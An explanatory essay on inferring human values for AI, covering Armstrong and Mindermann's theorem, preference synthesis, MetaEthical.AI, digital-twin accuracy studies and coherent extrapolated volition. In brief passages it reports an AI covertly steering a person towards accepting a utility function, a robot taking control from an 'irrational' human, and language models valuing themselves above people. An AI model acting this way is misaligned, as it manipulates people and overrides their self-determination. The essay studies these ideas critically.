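Mara's choices depend on what she values and also on how she gets from her values to an action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the way she gets there her planner. It covers her skill, her forgetfulness and her biases. In symbols,

π = p(R)

where R is her reward function, p is her planner, and π is her policy, a full account of what she would do in every situation. The AI can observe only the policy. Knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 doesn't tell you what the numbers are, and the AI has the same trouble with p and R.

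Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI knows Mara's policy and surroundings perfectly, so it can predict every slice of cake she eats. Even then, any reward function fits the evidence, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces Mara's behaviour anyway.

They then apply an earlier result about regret, which is the gap between the best score available under the true reward function and the score the AI gets. If the AI assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, its regret under some reward function it can't rule out is at least half the worst possible.

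Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged, so that ambiguity is harmless. Watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments can resolve most of the others, but more environments may not help if the person makes mistakes.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many curves fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that would work here. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, as the universal prior does. Three absurd explanations of Mara turn out to be very simple, and all of them fit everything she does:

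- Mara is perfectly rational. Her reward function gives 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and she always takes the action with the highest reward. She ate the cake because she wanted to, and she announced the diet because she wanted to announce it.
- Mara is perfectly anti-rational. Her reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest reward. She hates cake and hates announcing diets, and does both.
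- Mara values nothing. Her reward function gives 0 to everything, and her planner just produces her behaviour, like a very long list of reflexes.

In any explanation that fits, running the planner on the reward function reproduces her behaviour. So no such explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the behaviour. Each of the absurd explanations is that program plus a few extra lines.

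A sensible explanation needs more information, because it has to include how strongly cake tempts her at six in the evening, how much less it tempts her at noon, and how far she overestimates her willpower. Suppose the absurd explanations each add 100 bits to the program for her behaviour and the sensible one adds 1,000. Under the universal prior, each absurd explanation is then 2^900 times as likely as the sensible one.

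Even if the AI found the sensible explanation, that Mara wants friends and good health but pursues them imperfectly, it would also find the opposite one. There, she wants loneliness and illness, but a reversed planner makes her act against those goals, so she behaves exactly the same way. The two explanations differ by only a couple of minus signs, so a preference for simplicity wouldn't help the AI choose between them. If it chose the second, it would try to make her lonely and ill.

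Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the three absurd explanations are among the simplest, and that a sensible explanation and its mirror image are about equally simple. The proof requires a "reasonable" programming language, one that can briefly express operations such as "take the highest" or "reverse the sign", because someone could otherwise rig a language so that the true explanation of Mara is the single character 0. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not make the sensible explanation the simplest.

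It is only a conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is more complicated than the absurd ones, but there is evidence for it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to specify the size of each such effect for each person. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian respondents explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in a study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, some participants changed their minds about the rational answer after hearing an argument. So a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour would also have to include information about who was judging it, which isn't in the behaviour itself.

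Even if the conjecture is false, the AI might not be much better off. If the sensible explanation were as simple as the absurd ones, the AI would still have no reason to choose the sensible one, which describes Mara as her friends know her.

### What the theorem leaves open

Mara's friend can easily tell that she wants to stick to her diet and keeps giving in. The theorem applies to him as well, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation alone. One might be that regret is evidence of a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions would let an AI infer the rest from data.

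The theorem also matters much less to an AI that only has to predict. All three absurd explanations predict Mara's next slice of cake perfectly. An AI needs to separate her values from her mistakes only when it tries to do better for her than she does for herself. Much of today's chatbot training on human preferences avoids the issue for a similar reason. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on these methods, notes that in practice developers aim for good performance on specific skills and do not measure how well a model fits particular values.

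Looking inside the agent may help identify its values when behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and think his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want Bob himself, think he has the better hand, and hope to flatter him by letting him win. These two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

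Her internal algorithm could show whether she wants the money or Bob. If she wants the money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half. If she wants Bob, she estimates that chance from his manner and calls when it is below one half. But this works only if the observer can tell which part of the algorithm represents her chance of winning, and a brain, unlike some programs, does not label its variables.

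### What happens when the theory of error is wrong

The formula with β already makes the normative assumption that Mara's mistakes are random. Armstrong and Mindermann report 2015 work by Owain Evans and colleagues showing that this assumption can fail because people also make the same mistake repeatedly. Unlike random mistakes, repeated ones don't average out as the data grow. If Mara buys cake on 200 evenings out of 300, the AI's estimate is still 0.69, but its standard error falls from about 0.39 to about 0.12, so the AI becomes much more confident that she prefers cake.

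*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes an experiment in which young children repeated the same mistake. Researchers showed each child a tray with five treats and a tray with two, then gave the child the tray they had not pointed at. Three-year-olds often kept pointing at the tray with five, although they understood the rule. An observer who inferred their wants from their choices would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

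One repair is to include the repeated mistake in the formula. Suppose temptation near the café adds 2 to the pull of cake. The real difference in value is then 0.69 − 2 = −1.31, so Mara prefers to go without cake. This version predicts that she will add cake only about one time in five when she orders her lunches on a Sunday, with no cake in sight.

If that is what she does, her behaviour fits the AI's theory, but it fits another theory just as well. Mara may really value cake at +0.69, and on Sundays a fit of guilt takes 2 away from it. Both theories predict the same behaviour on evenings and Sundays. To choose between them, the AI has to assume that Mara is a better judge either when she plans ahead or when she is outside the café.

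Evans and colleagues built systems that infer people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. A later approach starts from an almost rational planner and lets it adapt to the behaviour of someone who makes systematic mistakes. Both make progress on mistakes that the designers' model can represent. Citing a 2017 paper by Smitha Milli and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann warn that when the model leaves something out, the AI can make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

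Even a correct theory of error would create a danger, because an AI that concluded Mara was irrational about cake could raise its score by making the choice for her. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that a robot that best served people's preferences would "take control away from an irrational human". They add that their mathematics doesn't yet capture self-determination, so it leaves out the value Mara places on controlling her own life.

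### Building a utility function from mental pictures

In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong tries to supply the missing assumptions. He explains the agenda in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). His central assumption is that people's preferences lie in their mental models, the simplified versions of the world in which they judge one thing better than another. People's actions and words can both mislead, but he argues that someone who lies about a preference usually knows it, because what they say doesn't match their mental model.

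The procedure has roughly six steps:

1. The AI looks for partial preferences, which are judgments inside one of these small pictures. Armstrong's example is someone who would like to take a friend to a film. The picture contains the film and the friend and leaves out nearly everything else in the universe. Mara's pictures might include "that cake would be lovely" and "I'd be ashamed to give up by Thursday".
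2. It fills gaps by working out how she would answer hypothetical questions. These have to be short, because a long one might talk her into a new opinion.
3. It works out what each picture refers to. It has to find whatever in her brain stands for "cake" or "I", and it does so by checking which things in the world her internal states track.
4. It extends each partial preference to cover every possible world, puts them all on a common scale and gives each a weight for its strength.
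5. It combines them. Preferences about the world simply add up. Armstrong thinks preferences about what sort of person to be are more fragile, so he combines those in a way that stops any of them from losing too much.
6. It lets her meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences, change the weights and even parts of the method.

Each step has a default, so the procedure always produces an answer. Armstrong wants the answer to be adequate, and he distrusts elegant ones. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, his earlier essay on the idea, defines an adequate result as one that isn't disastrous by the person's current values and that gives strong values a strong influence. Its main example is a person torn between eating bacon and staying slim, and its basic formula is

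total reward = Σ max(0, Σ w(v) × e(v, R)) × R

The inner sum runs over the person's values v, where w(v) is the strength of a value and e(v, R) is how far it endorses a reward R. The outer sum runs over the rewards. The limit at zero is there because a thought like "I'm not worried about my weight" should cancel a wish to be slim without creating a wish to be fat.

Suppose Mara's liking for cake has a strength of 0.6 and her wish to keep to her diet has a strength of 0.5. She also has a meta-preference, with a strength of 0.4, for being someone who keeps her promises to herself. It endorses the diet by 0.5 and opposes the cake by 0.5, so it can change the strength of each by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. To prevent circular arguments, the scheme puts her values in an order, lets each one adjust only those after it, and then averages the results over every possible order. The meta-preference comes before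 each of the other two in half of the orders, so on average her liking for cake falls by 0.1 to 0.5 and her wish to keep to the diet rises by 0.1 to 0.6.

Eating cake every evening then scores 0.5 and never eating it scores 0.6. If eating it only on Saturdays gave her half the pleasure and kept four-fifths of the diet's value, it would score 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.73, so the AI would suggest that.

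The theorem doesn't apply to the agenda, because the agenda uses what happens inside Mara's head as well as what she does. It treats a preference as mistaken if that preference rests on a false belief. If she is dieting only because she thinks her friends will like her more, and they won't, the AI should serve her wish for their affection instead of the diet. But nothing in her brain labels these mental pictures as her values, and Armstrong accepts that the designers choose to treat them that way.

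One critic, who cared about the existence of happy experiences, asked Armstrong how standard machine learning could extend that preference to every possible physical system when nobody knows which systems have experiences. Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't do this yet and assigned the problem to the step that works out what a person's mental pictures refer to. Another critic doubted that these pictures exist before anyone asks about them. If offered tea or coffee, he might imagine a large coffee and a small tea only because of how the question was worded. Armstrong replied that the person's more general tastes would help decide between them, as would meta-preferences about how to choose.

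The same critic pointed out that a different theory of the mind, such as Freud's, would produce a different utility function. Armstrong conceded this but asked whether either function would be dramatically wrong. He told the Future of Life Institute that if a small change to the procedure led to disaster, something would have gone wrong with the whole approach. That is a sensible standard, but so far he has tried the procedure only on an artificial agent, in *Full toy model for preference learning*, and afterwards he suspected there was a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. The definition of partial preferences has also been hard to settle. He rewrote it in *toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* and later marked the new version obsolete.

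People also dislike being told what they want. If the AI tells Mara that she really prefers cake on Saturdays, she may reject the answer because it came from a machine. Armstrong suggested involving the person in building the function. He also suggested that if the designers were confident the function was safe, they might want the AI to steer the person subtly towards accepting it. A commenter objected that people who discovered the steering would trust the AI less and rebel more. The objection is especially strong for Mara, because steering her would violate one of the values the function is supposed to contain.

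### Finding a decision algorithm in the brain

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI requires far more information than a collection of mental pictures. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku's introduction to the project, assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the brains of the people in it. Ku has written the code for a program that would use these to identify what a person believes and values.

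The AI first looks for the decision algorithm that Mara's brain carries out, described in terms of beliefs, preferences and choices. To test whether a description matches the brain, the AI compares two results. It gets the first by letting the brain run for a moment and then translating its new state into beliefs and preferences. It gets the second by translating the old state and then running the algorithm. If the translation is right, the two results are the same.

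More than one description might pass, and *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* lists criteria for choosing among them. The best description compresses the brain's workings well, explains as much of the brain as possible, and portrays an agent whose beliefs obey the laws of probability and who chooses suitable means to its ends. Requiring suitable means counts against the anti-rational Mara, who always does what she likes least, and requiring as full an explanation as possible should count against the Mara who values nothing. But these requirements are normative assumptions as well. Ku calls the general policy of interpreting people as reasonable "charity", and an AI that follows it could misread someone who really is unreasonable.

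The algorithm also covers decisions about what to value. Mara may have standards for these decisions, such as trusting plans she made calmly over cravings. The algorithm would simulate every way she might develop and combine the resulting values. It would give more weight to futures that better met her standards, were more likely, or left her more like herself. Ku uses "distortion" for any change in her values that comes from something other than these decisions, such as noise, bias or mere association.

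One questioner asked how the AI could recognise a distortion, since "one person's bias may be another person's taste", and he thought such quirks were much of what makes people unique. Ku replied that a distortion is only a change that the person's own higher standards don't govern, and that there is probably no ideal that all agents share. Mara's quirks are therefore not judged by an outside standard of rationality, but the result depends on whether she has higher standards of her own and whether the AI identifies them correctly.

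Another critic doubted that a brain alone contains enough information to reveal a person's values. An engineer who takes a thermostat apart can't tell whether it is meant to warm or cool the room without knowing whether its switch runs a heater or an air conditioner. Ku answered that brains, unlike thermostats, reason about the causes of their own sensations, so the way a brain works shows what its thoughts refer to. This reply is plausible for Mara's thoughts about cake, which she can see and taste, but harder to apply to a vague wish for control over her life.

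One reader asked how the system would choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst, since it only ranked outcomes. Ku agreed that it should rank lotteries over outcomes instead, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Another reader doubted that anyone could carry out the calculations. Ku answered that nearly all of them were possible in principle, though the difficulty might be "super-duper exponentially exponential". Automated tests covered about 42 per cent of the code's procedures, mostly the easier ones. Nobody can run the program on a real brain, so nobody has tested whether it can tell the sensible Mara from the absurd ones.

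### What should a definition of values do?

The proposals differ in how they define a person's values. In *Desiderata for a model of human values*, Sotala (2015) lists eight criteria for such a definition and applies them to Sezener's proposal from the same year. Sezener treats a person as an agent that maximises a sum of rewards, and uses the universal prior to find the program that generates the rewards.

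| Criterion | Sotala's verdict on Sezener |
|---|---|
| Helps engineers build and check safe AI | Useful if correct, but nobody can compute it exactly |
| Fits what psychologists know | Probably too simple, since the brain seems to have several systems for valuing things |
| Makes testable predictions | Too general to test |
| Explains what values do in the mind | Hardly, because the reward function is a black box |
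| Connects with existing theories | Possible, but not yet done |
| Handles inner conflict and desires about desires | Seems to exclude them |
| Handles values that change | Treats the reward function as fixed |
| Extends old values to new situations | No obvious way to do so |

Sezener's assumption about rationality also implies that Mara wants cake, since she keeps buying it and is assumed to maximise her reward.

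Armstrong's agenda handles inner conflict much better because its procedure includes meta-preferences, but it describes Mara at a single time and gives less detail on how she will change. Ku's proposal includes both her higher standards and her possible futures. Neither yet makes predictions that a psychologist could test.

In the 2016 paper, Sotala's own definition starts from the brain's system for learning from reward. He suggests that values are concepts that summarise situations a person has found rewarding, and that good or bad feelings attach to these concepts and guide later choices. He draws on evidence that wanting something and liking it involve different brain processes. If Mara craves cake outside the café but hardly enjoys eating it, Sotala would give the craving little weight. He calls his focus on liking a preliminary conjecture, and it too is a normative assumption. It might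 give too little weight to the goal of someone who wants to finish a marathon but dislikes almost every mile.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the search for a utility function. It argues that preferences leave out much of what values mean to people, and it shares Eckersley's objection to forcing separate values into a single function. Armstrong agrees that human preferences are very far from being a utility function, but he builds one anyway because he expects it to stay stable when an AI modifies itself. He says the procedure constructs this function rather than discovering it in the person. If Mara has no exchange rate between cake and her diet, the weights of 0.5 and 0.6 come partly from the procedure, and different defaults could have sent her to the café on Wednesdays as well.

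## How good are today's models of individual people?

Mara's behaviour alone may not reveal her values, but it can still help an AI predict her next choice. Researchers have tested such predictions on thousands of real people. Most of these researchers use a language model, a system that learns to continue text. They give it facts about one person, instruct it to answer questions as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own. Many call a model set up this way a digital twin.

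### Scoring a model against the person's own consistency

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults. In the summer of 2024, each participant spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer about their life and opinions. Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played five games for real money. The researchers gave each interview transcript to a language model and asked it to answer the survey as that participant. In the best-known result, which Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) recount in *Twin-2K-500*, the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own two weeks later.

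The researchers used this comparison because people's answers are unstable. Someone may misread a question, have no settled view or change their mind. Park's participants gave the same answer two weeks later only 79.5 per cent of the time, and a model can hardly be expected to predict changes that seem random even to the person answering.

A model can, however, predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose Mara answers a question at random, saying yes 80 per cent of the time and no otherwise. Two of her answers will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time, but a model that always predicts yes will be right 80 per cent of the time. If she instead gave the same badly informed answer every time, a model that repeated it would score 100 per cent.

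Dividing by the retest score also makes weak models look good. Park and colleagues report the raw scores in the latest version of their paper, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in place of the original GPT-4o. Always choosing the most common answer in the sample would have got 59.3 per cent of the survey answers right, which is 75 per cent of the retest score. A simulation that had only demographic details, such as age, race and politics, got 60.4 per cent right. With the interview it got 69.4 per cent, and with the interview and the person's other survey answers it got 72.8 per cent. The best simulation therefore covered about two-thirds of the distance between the score for the most common answer and the retest score.

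This is still substantial knowledge of individuals. The researchers had removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, so the model often had to infer the answer. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring it in about four in ten. Deleting a random 80 per cent of each transcript lowered the score by only 2.3 percentage points. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of this kind, although they collected the data before the company existed.

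### What five hundred answers add

Toubia and colleagues built a public dataset for making digital twins. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about personality, reasoning, money and other topics, and later repeated some of the questions. They scored each prediction by how close it was to the person's answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 83 per cent. On questions the researchers had held back, the twins scored 71.7 per cent, random guesses 59.2 per cent and the participants' own repeat answers 81.7 per cent.

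These scores don't show how much of the twins' success came from the personal details. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* by inviting the same people back for 19 new studies, which covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article and attitudes to algorithms that screen job applicants. The twins, which had hundreds of answers from each person, scored 0.748 for closeness, barely above the 0.746 for twins that had only 14 demographic facts. A language model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random guesses scored 0.629.

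The answers did more to help the twins rank people. The correlation between twins and humans rose from 0.145 with demographics alone to 0.197 with the full record, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar backgrounds who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. The full twins rank the two people correctly, but each answer is still off by one point.

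Personal information helped much more in Park's project than in Peng's. The difference in questions is a more likely reason than the newer language model. A person's opinions on one part of a social survey predict her opinions on another fairly well, but many of Peng's studies put people in situations unlike anything in their records. The newer model can't be the whole explanation, because Park's team had already found a clear gain with GPT-4o, and Peng's team got no better results from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro than from GPT-4.1.

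Peng's team also trained a conventional statistical program on the full records of up to 650 other participants, along with their answers to the exact question it had to predict. The correlation between its predictions and people's answers still stayed below 0.29. The records seem to contain little information about how someone will react to something new, so a better language model might not help much.

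### Predicting a crowd and predicting Mara

Twins that are wrong about individuals can still be useful for predicting a group's average answer, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In Peng's studies, the twins' average answer missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error to expect from asking only ten people. Unlike the error from a small sample, though, a bias that all the twins share would not shrink if more twins were added. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

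Park and colleagues also had mixed results when they simulated five published experiments. Their best simulations predicted well which experiments would have larger effects, with a correlation of 0.92, but overestimated the size of the effects by a median factor of 4.9.

An assistant that serves only Mara has no crowd over which to average its mistakes about her.

### Which people and questions are hardest to predict?

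Peng's twins were most accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Park and colleagues found that richer information reduced some of these gaps. With both the interview and the survey answers, the gaps by education and income fell below three percentage points, no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 points to 3.9.

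In Peng's studies, correlations were also lower for political questions and for questions where one answer sounds more respectable. In Park's money games, the simulations with the most information had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average player's choice for everyone and 0.21 for people's own second attempts. Park's team suggests that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. An AI that learned about Mara mainly from conversation could mistake the values she expresses for how she would act.

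Many of the errors make the twins seem more knowledgeable and logical than the people they model. When Toubia and colleagues asked for the number of African countries in the United Nations, 98.8 per cent of the twins answered correctly. In a guessing task where people chose the best strategy about 30 per cent of the time, the twins always chose it. This improvement probably comes from the underlying language model, which doesn't work out how a particular person would change her mind. The twins are therefore probably not idealised people who show what their human counterparts would say if they knew more.

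The same language model can add its own biases to a twin's answers. Peng's twins gave answers that were more accepting of algorithms in hiring than those of the people they represented, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. A twin of Mara with that bias would underestimate how much she minds an AI making decisions for her.

### More data and different training

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, tested whether ordinary survey records could produce good twins. They used a German household survey that has run for 41 years and collected more than 900 answers per person in 2023 alone. They built twins of 500 participants in 60 ways and tested the twins on 183 questions held back from the data used to build them.

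More information made the twins more accurate, but with diminishing gains. The best closeness score was 78.8 per cent, and the best correlation was 0.590, about three times the figure in Peng's studies. Twins built from raw questions and answers were more accurate than those built from a written summary of the person. Letting the model reason before answering improved the ranking of people but not the closeness score. However, the test questions came from the same survey as the answers given to the model, so these results mostly measure how well a model can fill in missing answers to a familiar kind of survey.

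Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected records of psychological experiments on 208,021 people. They compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions trained further to be useful assistants. The assistants were slightly worse at predicting what people did, and in the Qwen family the gap was larger in newer generations. This is a drawback for any design that uses one system both to help Mara and to model her.

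Telling the models a participant's age, education and questionnaire answers barely changed their predictions about that participant. But the transcripts already included the participant's earlier choices in the experiment, which may have supplied much of the useful information.

### Centaur

Further training can also make a model more human-like, at least by some measures. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychological experiments. They tested the resulting model, also called Centaur, on participants left out of the training data. Their scores imply that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 0.64 to the choice a person made, compared with about 0.56 for the original Llama and 0.57 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur also predicted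 people better than Llama did when the experiment had a new story, an extra option or an unfamiliar subject.

In these tests, Centaur was given the participant's real earlier choices before predicting the next one. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues explain why this makes the task easier in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025). In one of their games, the player repeatedly chooses between two options, one that pays out 80 per cent of the time and one that pays out 20 per cent, and the odds swap without warning halfway through. A program that just repeats the player's last choice will predict most rounds correctly, because players mostly stay with what works. But if the same program plays the game alone, it may never switch, even after the odds swap.

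When Centaur played this game with only its own earlier choices as a guide, in some runs it failed to switch after the odds changed. In another game, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had used different statistics and reported human-like exploration in the same game, so the two teams disagree about how well Centaur simulates people even on a task it was trained on.

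Other critics doubt that Centaur understands the experiments. In *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the model's input to test whether it understood its tasks or relied on superficial statistical cues. They argue that it has a fundamental problem understanding instructions. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* reports their view that it does not judge questions by their meaning. Sceptics cited by Science (2025) pointed out that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

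In their 2026 paper, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur still predicted people better than its base model did on experiments outside its training. But when Peng and colleagues built digital twins on Centaur, the twins performed worse than those built on GPT.

An AI that only has to predict Mara's next booking can use her real choices to correct its errors, and may not need a model that thinks as she does. In Hibbard's proposal, the modelled Mara has to explore a possible future by herself, and in Christiano's she has to deliberate for years. Each step depends on what the model did before, so an early departure from the real Mara could lead to larger ones.

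### Predicting what a patient would want

Doctors already face a version of this problem when a patient can't communicate. They usually ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, reviewed studies that compared such guesses with patients' own answers and found that the guesses were right 68 per cent of the time.

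In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp and colleagues (2024) propose training a language model on material a patient has produced, such as emails, social media posts and records of earlier treatment decisions. If Mara were unconscious after an accident, her doctors and family could ask the model which treatment she would want. Earp and colleagues argue that this is feasible and could respect her wishes better than an unaided guess, but their paper does not report a trial.

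The idea builds on an earlier proposal to predict a patient's wishes from the choices of similar patients. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objected that statistics about other people are the wrong kind of reason for deciding what happens to this patient. Training a model on the patient's own words is meant to answer that objection, but it can do so only if the model uses those words. Peng's digital twins had hundreds of personal answers and still behaved much like twins that had only demographic data.

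Critics also worry that families and doctors will defer too readily to a machine's answer. Some patients may care more about having someone they love make the decision than about an accurate prediction. A model could account for that wish if its data included it, but then the right response would be to let that person decide.

One question in the study by Toubia and colleagues suggests how badly a twin could misjudge a medical choice. They asked people to imagine a flu that kills 10 per cent of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5 per cent of those who take it. About 45 per cent of people refused the vaccine, but only 4 per cent of their twins did, so at least four in ten participants refused a vaccine that their twin accepted. Those people would probably object if a doctor followed the twin's answer. However, this was a hypothetical question from a study of bias,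 and a model trained on a patient's own medical history might do better.

### Measuring a language model's preferences and changing them

In the experiment closest to the full comparison loop, the AI is a language model and a simulated citizens' assembly takes Mara's place. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues began by measuring what language models appear to prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a coffee mug or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and made it choose one. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

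Next, they fitted a utility function to the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If a weekend with friends has an average utility of 0.9, a weekend alone has 0.3, and each has a variance of 0.5, then the distance is 0.6 and the model should choose the friends about 73 per cent of the time.

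The fitted utilities correctly predicted GPT-4o's choice for 92.0 per cent of the held-back pairs, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. Larger models were generally more consistent, and the largest rarely preferred x to y and y to z but z to x. Mazeika's team concluded that these models have value systems of their own. Some of the values were alarming, including cases in which a model valued itself above human beings.

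The researchers then trained a model to bring its preferences closer to those of the simulated assembly. They report that this reduced its political bias and that the change carried over to situations outside the training. So developers can measure a model's stated preferences and move them closer to a target. But this target came from simulated citizens, so any error in how they represent real people could pass into the trained model.

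One objection to the measure is that it forces the model to pick an outcome even if it has no preference. Language models can also favour an option because of its position. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the first option 63 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues allow for this by reversing the order, but a model that always picked the first option would then score 50–50 on every pair and look indifferent between the outcomes. That bias couldn't produce the 92.0 per cent, but random answers are an easy baseline to beat. A model that had only learned which outcomes people describe as good would also choose consistently.

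Mazeika's team could estimate the utility of an outcome from the internal activity of larger models, which suggests that the ranking is more than a product of the question format. It is less clear that the ranking controls what a model does. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that giving language models personas often changed how they described themselves, and usually made the descriptions more stable, without a corresponding change in behaviour. A model trained to state the same preferences as the assembly might therefore act differently when carrying out a task.

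### From survey answers to considered judgement

All these tests check predictions against people's answers, most of which took a few seconds to give. An AI that plans Mara's future would need her judgement of things she has never experienced, such as having a machine arrange most of her week for ten years. She might answer a survey question about this the same way today and in a fortnight, but her answer could still change after she tried it for a month or talked it over with her friend. A twin that had learned to reproduce her survey answers would have no data from the trial or the conversation.

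## Would a better-informed version of a person have one definite set of values?

Many philosophers believe that what Mara would think after such a trial or conversation matters more than her survey answer. They think that what is good for a person is what she would want if she were fully informed, so her present wishes can be mistaken.

### Advice from a better-informed self

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes two ways that what a person wants can differ from what is good for them. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want to eat it, although he would love it. Sobel traces the usual remedy to John Stuart Mill, who thought that the better of two options for a person is the one she prefers when she knows both well.

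Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that we test a desire by confronting it with the relevant facts, vividly and repeatedly, to see whether it survives. But a fully informed version of a person would never need a train timetable, so an AI that copied what she wanted for herself would never look one up for the actual person. Peter Railton's 1986 refinement avoids this kind of problem by asking what the informed version would want her actual self to want, if she were going to be in that self's position. Because the informed version acts as an adviser, philosophers speak of ideal-adviser theories as well as full-information theories.

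In 1994, Michael Smith applied a similar idea to reasons for action, arguing that you have reason to do what you would want yourself to do if you were fully rational. He also defended the much stronger claim that fully rational people would end up wanting the same things.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) turned this kind of idealising into a goal for an AI. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls taking box A Fred's "decision" and having box B his "volition", because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

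The proposal supplies missing facts and also lets people think faster or for longer. Someone who planned to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might prefer a much easier way after another week's thought.

Yudkowsky also asks what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he has to stop Steve from hurting others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

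The last direction is growing up further in the company of other people. Yudkowsky doesn't want a model of the person Fred would become if he made all his decisions alone in a padded cell. The full proposal extrapolates everyone's values in these ways and acts where the results agree, but most of the difficulties already arise with one person.

Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how much to trust a result. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to Mara as she is now. It is short if she would readily agree once it was explained, medium if she would need a long education before it seemed obvious, and long if she would find it incomprehensible. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is. "Muddle" is how much the result contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if you brought one and complain if you didn't.

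Yudkowsky thinks that people who help their friends should extrapolate only a short distance from what those friends now want, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of running each other's lives. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision. Yudkowsky does not apply the same limit to an AI. He thinks a genie who warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it anyway would not be helping him.

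Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes the proposal as unsuitable for a project's first advanced AI. The proposal would require the AI to pursue an open-ended goal on its own, which is harder to make safe than a limited task. Even phrases like "know more" are difficult to define.

### What the argument needs

An AI that took its goals from an idealised Mara would be relying on three premises:

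1. There is a definite person who counts as the idealised Mara.
2. She would reach the same values by any reasonable route through the facts and arguments.
3. The real Mara has good reason to accept those values as the standard for her own life.

Fred's choice between the boxes is much simpler than most decisions about how to live. The better-informed Fred differs from the real one by a single fact, he can learn it in only one way, and the real Fred would thank you for telling him.

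### Can one mind compare every life it might lead?

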